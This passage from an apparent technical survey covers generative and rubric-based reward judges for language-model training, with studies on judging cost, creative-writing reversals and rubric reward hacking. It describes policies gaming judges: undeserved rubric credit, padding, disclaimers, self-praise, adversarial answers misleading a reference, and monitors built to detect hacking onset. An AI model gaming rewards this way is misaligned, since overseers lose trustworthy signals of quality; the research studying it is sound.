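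These results conflict less than they seem to. The generative judge clearly outperformed the scalar judge when both had the same modest set of preferences and the generative judge's verdicts were converted into rankings. GPT-4o-mini roughly matched a scalar model that had far more training data. Weng and colleagues, using the same Skywork model, likewise found that rubrics helped mainly on tasks with explicit instructions and made little difference in writing. A developer with few labels but a capable language model therefore has more reason to choose a generative judge than a developer who can use a scalar model trained on millions of preferences.

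### The cost of judging in tokens and hours

A generative judge may write hundreds of tokens for each verdict. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* measures how much this reasoning helps, using one 8-billion-parameter judge that can either name the better answer in its first token or reason first. The judge's average score across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 77.6 with the immediate verdict and 84.2 with reasoning.

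The judge can also reason only when it is unsure. It first gives an immediate verdict, and the program measures the gap between the probabilities of "A" and "B" and the total probability of other words. If both measures indicate doubt, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the judge reason. This kept the average at 84.3 and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The saving was 39% on the easier RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench. In policy training it might be closer to 6%, because the answers in a group come from the same policy and are often hard to tell apart. A scalar Skywork model of the same size and model family averaged 83.2 without writing anything, so large amounts of training data can replace much of the reasoning on these tests.

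In policy training, the number of judgments multiplies the cost of each one. The next table combines the training times that Wang and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter judges with the number of judgments per prompt that their settings imply:

| Reward | Judgments per prompt | Training time (hours) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Verdict probability | 8 | 10.5 | 35.8 |
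| RRC, answers ranked against each other | 28 | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| RRC, anchors | 64 | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| RRC, ranked against each other, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| RRC, anchors and eight votes | 512 | 11.8 | 41.3 |

Training with anchors took 29% more time than training with the scalar model and scored 6.2 points higher. But training time did not rise in proportion to the number of judgments. Eight votes required eight times as many judgments but added only 11% to 15% to the training time. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge on eight graphics processors and let them work while the policy was updating, so much of the judging took no extra time, although it used extra hardware.

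Even that doesn't explain why 64 comparisons with anchors took less time than 28 comparisons between answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the speed to having written the anchors in advance, which took about an hour on 16 processors. But ranking answers against each other needs no anchors, and sorting the answers takes about half a millisecond per batch. Unless the timed run used fewer anchors than the main experiment, the reported speed advantage remains unexplained.

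Token counts give a better idea of the computation. Suppose each judgment takes 300 tokens and each of the policy's eight answers takes 500. The policy then writes 4,000 tokens per prompt. The judge writes 2,400 if it compares each answer with one reference, 8,400 if it compares all pairs, and 19,200 if it compares each answer with eight anchors. With eight votes per comparison, the judge writes 153,600 tokens in the eight-anchor case, about 38 times as many as the policy. More votes and anchors improve the policy, but with diminishing returns, and at 256 anchors performance levelled off or fell slightly.

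Other timings are hard to compare with these. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a training step for the smallest policy took 121.6 seconds with random rewards, 131.6 seconds with the scalar model and 128.9 seconds with the generative judge. The generative judge looks faster than the scalar model partly because it used GPT-4o-mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers instead of the local machines. Jiao and colleagues report that their training method takes about 1.5 times the resources of standard methods, but this includes the separate rewards for each reasoning step, not just the judge. Their shopping site needs these extra resources only during training, because the deployed policy runs without the judge and decodes a single token to give its relevance grade.

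## Judges in creative writing: the more accurate judge often trains the weaker policy

Reasoning before a verdict usually makes a judge more accurate on fixed pairs of answers, as RM-R1's benchmark gains suggested, but it doesn't necessarily make the judge's rewards better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested this on short stories by comparing judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the answer-only judges usually trained the higher-rated policy.

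### How the judges learned

The stories came from LitBench, a collection of pairs of stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. The story with more votes counts as the better one. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs, each shown in both orders, to name the better story without reasoning. On 1,000 other pairs, its choices matched the votes 79% of the time. They then froze the model and used it as the reference evaluator, much as Gao and colleagues had used their gold reward model.

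The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained on about 21,800 further pairs that the reference had relabeled. The answer-only judges learned by imitation to output the correct letter. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO. They wrote eight judgments per pair and were rewarded for each correct verdict but, as in RM-R1, not for the reasoning itself. Neither kind of judge was asked to write criteria.

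The reasoning judges also received a bonus for reaching the right verdict in both orders, but it had practically no effect because it doubled every correct reward in a group, and GRPO's normalization cancels that factor.

GRPO was by far the best of the methods the team tried for teaching a 4-billion-parameter judge to reason about stories. Before training, the judge agreed with the reference on 60.0% of pairs. Training it on its own successful reasoning raised this to 60.7%, training it to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning to 64.7%, and GRPO to 83.2%.

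### Online direct preference optimization

The policies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, learned by an online version of direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Xu and colleagues had used offline with Rubric-ARM. For a prompt $x$ with preferred story $y^+$ and rejected story $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

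where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the loss that trains a scalar reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of each score. Lowering it makes the preferred story more likely relative to the rejected one.

At the start the policy equals its frozen copy, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. A pair's influence on the policy weakens as the bracket grows. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the value in most runs, that influence falls to half its initial strength when the bracket reaches about 55. For two stories of 500 tokens, this means each token of the preferred story becomes about 6% more likely and each token of the other about 5% less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket only has to reach 11, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the frozen copy.

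*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) credits the original form of DPO to Rafailov and colleagues. That form needs a set of preferences but no external reward model. Online DPO, however, uses a judge during training. At each step, the current policy writes two new stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the program discards the pair.

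The method suits pairwise judges because it doesn't require converting a verdict into a number. The loss also doesn't depend on how much better the preferred story is, so a narrow win counts as much as an obvious one. Because the judge keeps evaluating new stories, a policy can keep exploiting a weakness in the judge in ways that a fixed set of pairs would not reward.

In a separate set of runs with an answer-only judge, the policies that could move furthest did best. Peak ratings from the reference were about 360 with $\beta$ at 0.1 and 1,122 with $\beta$ at 0.002. These ratings stop at step 260, so the gap may mostly reflect how little progress the tightly constrained policies had made by then.

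### The reversal

Every ten steps, Raychev and colleagues saved stories from each policy for the reference to compare. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a lead of $D$ points implies a win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table gives the lead of the policy trained with the answer-only judge over the one trained with the reasoning judge of the same size:

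| Policy | Judge | Lead at peak | 95% interval | Lead, average of five best snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | −19 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 94 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 24 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 159 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 141 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 25 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 193 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 243 |

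The answer-only judge did better in seven of eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 Elo, which is equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero.

Those intervals reflect only which comparisons entered the ratings, not variation between training runs, and each setting has only one run per judge. If the two kinds of judge were equally good, one of them would still win at least seven of eight settings about 7% of the time. The settings also aren't independent, because four of them use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges. If the reasoning judge in that pair happened to be unusually poor for its kind, it would have lowered half the results.

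Ratings also fluctuate from one snapshot to the next. In another comparison, a policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 within ten steps, about as much as the average gap between the two kinds of judge. The averages over five snapshots are therefore more reliable than the peaks, and they show a lead of 107 Elo with the same seven wins.

A developer training on real preferences wouldn't have the reference needed to choose the peak. If they used the final snapshot instead, the average gap would be larger, close to 200 Elo, because the policies trained with answer-only judges lost an average of 60 Elo after their peak and the others lost 130.

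In one such decline, between steps 320 and 460, a policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge fell from 803 to 501 in the reference's ratings while rising from 1,808 to 1,972 in its own judge's. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared. The policy was learning to write in ways that its own judge rated highly but the reference did not.

The judges differed in training as well as format. The reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and the others by imitation, and the team says it compared two training recipes. When the original 4-billion-parameter model served as the judge, with no judge training, having it reason first produced the better policy, with a peak of 542 against 476. After judge training the order reversed, with a peak of 803 for the reasoning judge and 961 for the other. These are again single runs, but they make it more likely that something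 in the GRPO recipe, rather than reasoning itself, held the reasoning judges back.

The recipe may also be at fault, because training the judge for longer didn't always help. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. The version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. Both versions used the same format and method, so neither can explain the difference. It could still be chance, since they trained only one policy with each version.

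### Larger judges and larger policies

Judge size affected the policy's rating about as much as any other factor in the study. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Ratings rose less consistently with the size of reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a slightly higher rating than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 to 1,451).

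Across all 16 runs, each doubling in the size of an answer-only judge was associated with about 136 more Elo, and each doubling in the size of the policy with about 176. For reasoning judges, the figures were 116 and 119. These estimates come from a formula with six coefficients fitted to only 16 data points, so its good fit is unsurprising, and they are better read as a summary of these runs than as a general rule.

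Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 use the policy to judge its own answers, so the judge can't be larger than the policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, using a judge the same size as the policy resulted in an Elo about 230 points lower than using the largest judge. However, a gain seen at 4 billion parameters may not hold at a trillion.

A developer could also make the policy larger instead of the judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,645 over its five best snapshots, while a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,513. With reasoning judges, the pairing with the larger judge scored higher (1,488 to 1,402). But a larger policy needs more compute every time someone uses it, whereas the judge runs only during training.

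With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest policy also stopped improving earliest. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smallest policies near the end of training. This may be because a more capable policy finds the judge's weak points sooner, but the team didn't test this.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is a weak guide

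Researchers knew about the gap between a judge's accuracy and its value in training before anyone measured it for reasoning judges. The main earlier studies, from 2024 and 2025, used reward models that output scores.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten scalar models on the same preferences but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the reference for the other nine. They measured how much of the gain from training on the reference a policy still made when it trained on a substitute. If the reference raises a policy's score by 2 points and the substitute raises it by 1.2, the policy has made 60% of the possible gain. Accuracy correlated with this measure at 0.75 when the reward model was used to pick the best of several answers, and at 0.64 when it was used to train a policy with proximal policy optimization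 (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. With PPO, accuracy therefore left about 60% of the variation in this measure unexplained.

These figures use a model's judgments as a proxy for human taste. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead. They had nine reward models choose preferred and rejected answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set of choices with offline DPO. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting policies. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that people liked less. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error.

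The same experiment also gives some support for static accuracy. A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers that real users had judged predicted people's ratings of the policy it trained fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77. It predicted them even better when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area. Across developers, a reward model's size was a poor guide to how people rated its policy. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, trained the lowest-rated policy, which scored well below the policy trained by a model with 8 billion.

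Mathematical solutions can be judged without relying on taste. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how far 14 reward models misled a policy that chose the highest-scoring of many solutions, then checked which static tests would have predicted this. Pairs built like RewardBench's explained at most 3% of the differences between reward models, while tests that compared three correct solutions with three wrong ones, drawn from various models, explained up to 94%.

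Length accounts for part of the failure. In the RewardBench-style pairs, people wrote the correct solutions, which averaged 219 tokens, and a model wrote the wrong ones, which were much longer. A reward model could do well on these pairs by preferring shorter solutions, but that doesn't help it choose among solutions of similar length. But Kim and colleagues caution against designing a test around this one measure, because the tests that predicted it best were not the best predictors of policies trained by PPO.

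Raychev and colleagues' static test has a similar weakness, because it consists of stories written by people, while the judges later had to compare stories written by a model. Wen and colleagues tried a possible remedy, testing judges on answers the policy wrote before training, but found no consistent improvement. Including more answers per prompt helped more.

Accuracy also doesn't measure which pairs a judge gets wrong. Suppose two judges each err on 20 of 100 pairs of stories. One errs at random, so the effects of its mistakes on the policy largely cancel out. The other errs whenever the worse story ends with a twist. A policy trained with the second judge soon learns to end stories with twists, and the judge then errs on many more than 20 pairs in 100. Raychev and colleagues show that a wrong verdict changes a DPO update by an amount that depends on the pair, so equal error rates can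 produce different policies. They kept no record that would show whether this happened in their runs.

Another explanation is learning speed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when a reward model gives its answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores can therefore train the policy better for a while. This explanation doesn't transfer easily to online DPO, where every retained verdict enters the loss in the same way, however close the two stories are.

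In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), policies did best with reward models of moderate accuracy, an early parallel to the judge saved at 79.2%. The Qwen team wrote in its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that existing benchmarks did not accurately predict how well a reward model would train a policy. Newer benchmarks still have this problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and its ranking of them correlates at only 0.37 with the ranking of the policies they trained, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. These figures are rough, since the printed values are consistent with a ranking of only six models.

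### How far to trust the reference

The reversal depends entirely on a reference that resembles one of the two models being compared. The reference is a Qwen3 model that was trained by imitation and answers immediately, and it supplied the labels for all the judges. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that failures in training and evaluation occur together when both rely on the same signal.

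Resemblance can't fully explain the result, since the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on human stories. But that pattern may not hold for other stories. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar text. If so, the answer-only judges' preferences and the reference's could shift in the same direction, and the reference would rate policies trained with those judges highly for that reason. The team proposes checking this by comparing the reference with the original Qwen3-32B on stories from early and late in training, but hasn't done so.

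The paper used a different judge, Qwen3-235B, to compare the best stories from each side in two settings. Qwen3-235B preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, made up of 17 of 40 with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter judges.

Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive. It doesn't establish which side writes better, but it is more informative about the size of the gap. The reference's ratings for these settings imply that the answer-only side should win about 60 of the 80 comparisons. The new, larger judge gave it 42 wins, with a 95% interval of about 33 to 50. The conversion from Elo is rough, and the new judge worked from different instructions, but most of the advantage seems to be specific to the reference. The new judge isn't very independent either, because it is also a Qwen3 model that answers immediately.

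With the 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot opened with the same line. A reader would notice this after a few stories, but a pairwise judge can't, because it compares only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, and a line they share gives it no reason to prefer either. The reference can't detect the repetition either, for the same reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes such changes as qualitative degradation, which can set in even when no measurement shows reward hacking. Stories from policies trained with reasoning judges also grew more alike, though in this setting they repeated fewer lines.

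The creative-writing study also didn't have people read the policies' stories. The reference matched Reddit votes on 79% of human stories, but its agreement with readers on the policies' stories is unknown. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged the same gap in their own design, which could not capture any mismatch between the reference's labels and what people want. The creative-writing study also covers only one kind of writing and one family of models, and it used the same 1,000 records to check the reference and the judges and to supply test prompts for the policies.

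### An experiment with the opposite result

In March 2026, seven months before these results, researchers at Meta and Yale had found the reverse. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they too trained Qwen3 judges to imitate a larger reference, in this case gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train policies. The judges gave each answer a score from 0 to 9, and the prompts covered general requests. Agreement in the table is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

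| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policy's rating by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics from the reference | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation of the reference's reasoning first | 85.9 | high to the end |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation of the reference's reasoning first | 89.3 | high to the end |

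The least accurate judge in the table trained one of the most successful policies, while the most accurate judge trained one that failed. The two experiments therefore favor different formats, but both show that static accuracy isn't enough to determine which format is better. Their results on judge size are also partly consistent, since larger answer-only judges led to higher peaks and delayed the hacking but never prevented it.

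The results conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also failed in the earlier experiment. The judges that succeeded there learned by copying the reference's own reasoning. Raychev and colleagues couldn't do this because their reference doesn't write out any reasoning. When they had a judge imitate another model's reasoning, its accuracy reached only 64.7%, and they didn't pursue that method further.

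In both experiments, the reference gave higher ratings to policies trained with judges that shared its format, whether that was reasoning first or answering at once. Two experiments can't establish this as a rule, but the match explains both results without assuming that either format is better at recognizing good writing. The earlier result also has a flaw, because its successful policies earned their ratings with answers that misled the reference, as described in "Policies that exploit rubric judges".

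### What carries over to judges that write criteria

Neither experiment trained a judge to write rubrics. RM-R1 most closely resembles Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, so their result gives good reason not to treat RM-R1's benchmark scores as evidence that it would train a better policy. The result gives weaker reason to expect RM-R1 to do worse than a judge that answers immediately, because RM-R1's main version first learned from other models' reasoning.

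The result is weaker evidence about judges whose training also rewards their reasons or rubrics, such as R-Align or C2. Lai and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse while its accuracy rises. That would be consistent with a reasoning judge becoming more accurate but less useful between steps 250 and 300. Raychev and colleagues also mention that a judge may learn reasoning that supports the labels on familiar stories but fails on new ones, though they didn't examine the reasoning.

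The table's row with rubrics is the most direct evidence. Each request had its own rubric, written from the reference, and these rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. The trained judge gained only two points, and the policy trained with it still learned to exploit it. Good criteria evidently don't stop a policy from exploiting a judge that applies them without reasoning. Nobody has run the same test with a judge that reasons about each criterion before scoring.

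All these judges stayed fixed while the policy changed. Kimi K2's critic instead keeps learning from the policy's latest answers, which might prevent or at least delay the late declines that Raychev and colleagues saw. An answer-only judge writes hardly more than a scalar model does, but neither experiment included a scalar baseline like those in the previous section, so the results aren't evidence in favor of scalar models.

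## Policies that exploit rubric judges

In the story-writing runs, some policies scored higher and higher with their own judge while the reference rated them lower and lower. A rubric splits the score into separate criteria, so researchers can check each one to find where such a judge goes wrong, which an overall verdict doesn't show. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked individual criteria for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

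A rubric-based reward can fail because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important, in which case even a judge that applies it correctly may reward a worse answer. A judge that applies the rubric more accurately helps only with the first problem.

### One judge for training and three for checking

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. One judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their marks were not used in training. Since only the judge differs, any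 difference between the two scores comes from the judging. To find gaps in the rubrics, the researchers also had the three stronger judges compare answers without a rubric.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated how many of them all three stronger judges rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three stronger judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three stronger judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two of the three reject doesn't count as rejected, so the estimate is conservative.

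The team compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All figures are percentages, and the two middle columns describe answers from the untrained policy:

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel | Criteria wrongly credited | New credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | rose from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 75.8 | 19.8 | rose from 63 to 75 |
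| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

With the weak judge in medicine, about two in three new credits were undeserved by the end of training. The panel's score for the policy still rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept rising. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their share of undeserved credits grew by about as much.

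Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The two judges differ less when their grading is compared with that of human experts. On about 3,200 criteria per field that the experts had marked, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 on macro F1, as high as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But those tests used answers from older GPT-4 models, which had never trained against either judge. A gap of four to six points on such answers is evidently a poor guide to how well the judges will grade a policy that gains reward from their mistakes.

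### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 undeserved credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups of roughly equal size. One medical criterion can illustrate all three groups. It requires the answer to state that in pregnancy, plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood.

- **Partly met compound criteria (36%).** An answer says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but doesn't mention dilution. The judge credits the whole criterion for half of its content.
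- **Implied content credited as stated (35%).** An answer says that hemoglobin levels often fall in pregnancy even though the body makes more red cells. A reader who knows the subject can infer the dilution, and the judge credits the inference.
- **Loosely related content credited as a match (29%).** An answer says that the heart pumps more blood during pregnancy. That is true and on the same topic, but it is a different claim.

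The instructions explicitly required the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so clearer instructions may not help much. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions also hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have exploited the same few weaknesses more and more. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements would probably remove part of the largest group of errors.

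### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so the team proposes a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how close the policy's normal answers have come to the answers it would write if it could see the rubric.

The program first puts the rubric $C_i$ into the policy's instructions and has it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. It then calculates how probable the policy finds each answer $o_{ij}$ with the rubric and without it:

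$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell(o_{ij} \mid x_i) - \ell(o_{ij} \mid x_i, C_i)\right]$$

where $n$ is 300, $K$ is 10, $x_i$ is the prompt and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it. The gap is −0.5, which means that a typical token is only 0.61 times as likely when the policy can't see the rubric. If training raises the gap to −0.2, the factor becomes 0.82. On average the gap can't rise above zero, because it is an estimate of a KL divergence with the sign reversed.

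The correlation between the gap and the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 across the four main runs. Two quantities that rise during training will correlate somewhat anyway, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. With the weak judges, both peaked in the middle of training, but the training judge's own score peaked at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop.

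However, stopping at the right moment helped little here. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak.

The signal works because the rubric-guided answers are a good and stable target. Even before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when the policy could see the rubric, about twice the highest score its normal answers reached in the weak-judge run. But because the target answers are guided by the rubric, the gap can't show whether the rubric is incomplete. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept improving to the end of training, even though judges without the rubric rated the policy as having become worse.

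### Better rubric scores, worse answers

For that policy, the three stronger judges preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Neither verdict was a tie on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of those the judges chose the trained version when they used the rubric and the original when they did not.

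The judges without the rubric also rated five qualities and the answer as a whole from 1 to 7. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts:

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
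| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The answers became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. In medicine, training with the weak judge roughly doubled the overall decline. In science, the policy trained with the strong judge came closest to matching the original, but it won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

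The most likely cause is that rubrics mainly reward answers for what they include. In an automatic classification of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding something, such as a false claim. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria of the first kind and one against false statements, all with equal weight. A short, correct answer that includes four of the nine items scores 0.5. A longer answer that includes six but also makes a false claim scores 0.6, so training favors the longer answer.

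During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can meet those criteria by adding the same sentence to every answer. Answers also grew to nearly three times their original length. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more "contain" criteria tended to include more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The policy apparently made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric to test this explanation.

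The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because its instructions told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it steers the judges against the kind of answer that training had produced. No people rated the policies, and the team ran each setting only once.

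A stronger judge's approval doesn't prove that an answer is good. In the experiment by Meta and Yale, the policies that kept their high ratings to the end did so with adversarial answers that misled the reference judge. The panel here is harder to mislead this way because it combines three model families and wasn't used in training, but it could still share a bias with the training judge.

### Biases planted on purpose

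In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when the policy began to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is a normal rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, an answer that scores 0.4 on the rubric but praises itself earns 0.9. The policy trains on the combined reward, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

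Wang, Hao and colleagues planted four kinds of bias, one at a time, in training on VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. They date the start of hacking to the step where the biased reward has diverged from the clean one and the feature the bias favors has become common among top-scoring answers.

| Training data | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Detector's estimate |
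|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | polite or reassuring closing | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | stock phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers showed the feature in the first 60 steps, so a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each data set, the policy exploited a bias sooner when this ratio was higher. This may be because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that did not improve its quality. The pattern comes from only six runs, but if it holds, the first biases to watch for are those that favor features already more common in good answers.

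Self-praise started last and did the most damage. On IFBench, the policy that learned it on VerInstruct scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without a planted bias and 31.7 before training. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8. Arena-Hard scores did not consistently reflect the problem. The self-praising policy scored higher than the policy trained without the bias when both were trained on VerInstruct (10.5 vs. 8.5), but lower when both were trained on HealthBench (8.5 vs. 10.6). Kimi K2's prescriptive rubric against self-justification targets self-praise.

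The team also built an agent that searches the training logs for the point where hacking begins. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began. Its best version was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in the layout run, where the habit spread gradually. A general coding agent with the same underlying model was off by 198 steps, and versions using Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus were off by 269 and 274. Two simpler monitors, which examined sampled steps in isolation, missed three of the six cases entirely.

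The reported evaluation covers only the six runs in which hacking occurred and omits the two without it, which would have shown whether the agent raises false alarms. The agent was also better at finding when hacking began than at identifying how the policy did it. For example, it described the polite closings as padding with remarks about the answer, and the "feel free" phrases as an increase in length. Single planted biases are probably easier to find than natural ones because they leave conspicuous words or layouts in the answers. A policy that exploits a missing criterion for accuracy may leave no such obvious signs.

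### When the judge writes the criteria

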